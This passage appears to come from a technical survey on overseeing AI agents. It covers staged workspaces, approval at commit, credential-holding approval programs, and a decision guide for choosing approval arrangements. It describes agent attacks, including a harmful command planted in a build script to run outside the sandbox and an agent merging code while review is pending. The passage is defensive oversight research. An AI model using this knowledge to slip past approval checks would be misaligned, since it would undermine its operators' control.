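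Cordon copies the working folder before each command. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a more recent system that avoids most of this copying. Its workspaces share unchanged data with the original files, so setting up one with 1,000 files took 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac. When the agent finishes, the system compares the original files, the agent's version and the current files. It combines changes to different lines and reports a conflict if two agents have edited the same line. It can also run the project's tests first, because changes to different lines can still break each other.

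Zhao applied this arrangement to logs of 52 real coding sessions with 28,087 tool calls. A system that asks before every change would have interrupted 53.31% of the calls, or about 288 per session. Approval at commit would have interrupted 1.12%, or about six per session. Review time may not fall by the same 98%, because each of the six prompts covers a much larger change. Zhao's estimate of waiting time assumes five seconds per prompt, which is too short to read a large change properly.

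Some staged files need closer checks because they run later. For example, an agent can add a harmful command to a build script, and the command does nothing until a developer builds the project outside the protected workspace. Aegis OS therefore applies extra checks to build scripts and similar files at commit. It stopped all 80 attacks in Zhao's tests, including attacks of this kind, but Zhao designed both the attacks and the defence.

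People also need to see staged changes in a readable form. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) shows which lines changed in text files, which cells in spreadsheets and which slides in presentations. On 57 file-editing tasks, agents scored higher when they could look at these changes before submitting. The study did not test whether human approvers also catch more mistakes this way.

Finally, the agent must not be able to commit without the approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe an agent that holds the password for merging code while a person reviews the change in a separate window. The agent can merge whatever the reviewer decides. Their remedy is to give the password only to a small program that carries out the final action. Before acting, this program checks that:

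- the task went through the required approval on the path it actually took
- the approval used the policy version that applies to this task
- the content is identical to what the reviewer approved
- any decision reused from an earlier case still applies.

If the agent changes one word of the email after approval, the program does not send it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the path check on 999 artificial plans, and it made no mistakes. They have not compared the design with an approval system in daily use.

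### Choosing an arrangement

An operator can choose an arrangement for each type of task by asking the following questions in order:

1. Can the system undo every change at little cost, and will the alarm come while it still can? If so, monitoring with rollback is enough.
2. If not, can the agent list the exact calls before it starts? If so, approve the whole plan and refuse any other call.
3. If not, can the agent list the remaining calls once it has finished reading? If so, let it read freely and approve the plan before the first call that is hard to undo.
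4. If not, can the system hold the changes, and can the agent continue without real responses to the held calls? If so, let it finish on staged state and approve the result.
5. If not, approve a few steps at a time.

After choosing any of the arrangements in questions 2 to 5, the operator should ask whether an approver can answer before the delay does damage. If the approver is a program, it nearly always can. If the task needs a person's approval and nobody will be available, someone can approve limits in advance, as long as the company could bear the largest loss those limits allow before the monitor raises an alarm. Otherwise the agent should prepare the task and wait for approval.

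| Arrangement | Can the system undo the changes? | When can the agent list its calls? | Detection delay | Approver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring with rollback alone | Yes | Never, or not worth the effort | Shorter than the life of the checkpoints | None | Fixing bugs in a sandbox with no network access |
| Plan approval alone | No | Before it starts | Any alarm would come too late | Once, at the start | Paying 40 suppliers from a fixed list of checked invoices |
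| Free action, then plan approval | Only the early ones | After reading the records | Can be long during the free part | Once, partway through | Refunding a 2,000-dollar furniture order |
| Approval at commit | Not once customers have seen them | Only as it works | Must end before the commit | Once, at the end | Rewriting 50 product pages on a live website |
| A few steps at a time | No | Only a few at once | Must end before the next stage | Several times | Rebooking a stranded tour group, where each airline's answer affects the next booking |
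| Limits with monitoring | Partly | Not in advance | Short enough to keep the total loss bearable | Only beforehand | Refunding up to 100 dollars at night |
| Prepare and wait | No | Before it starts or after reading | Any alarm would come too late | Not available yet | Making an urgent 20,000-dollar payment to a new supplier at 3 a.m. |

Which approach is better for the same set of calls can depend on the size of the possible loss. Approving each 80-dollar refund costs more than it saves (see the previous section), so the shop should use limits with monitoring for those refunds. For a 2,000-dollar order, at the rates assumed for the payment batch, approval costs about 5 dollars more per task than monitoring but prevents about 10 dollars more harm, so the shop should have a person approve the plan after the agent has read the order and the policy.
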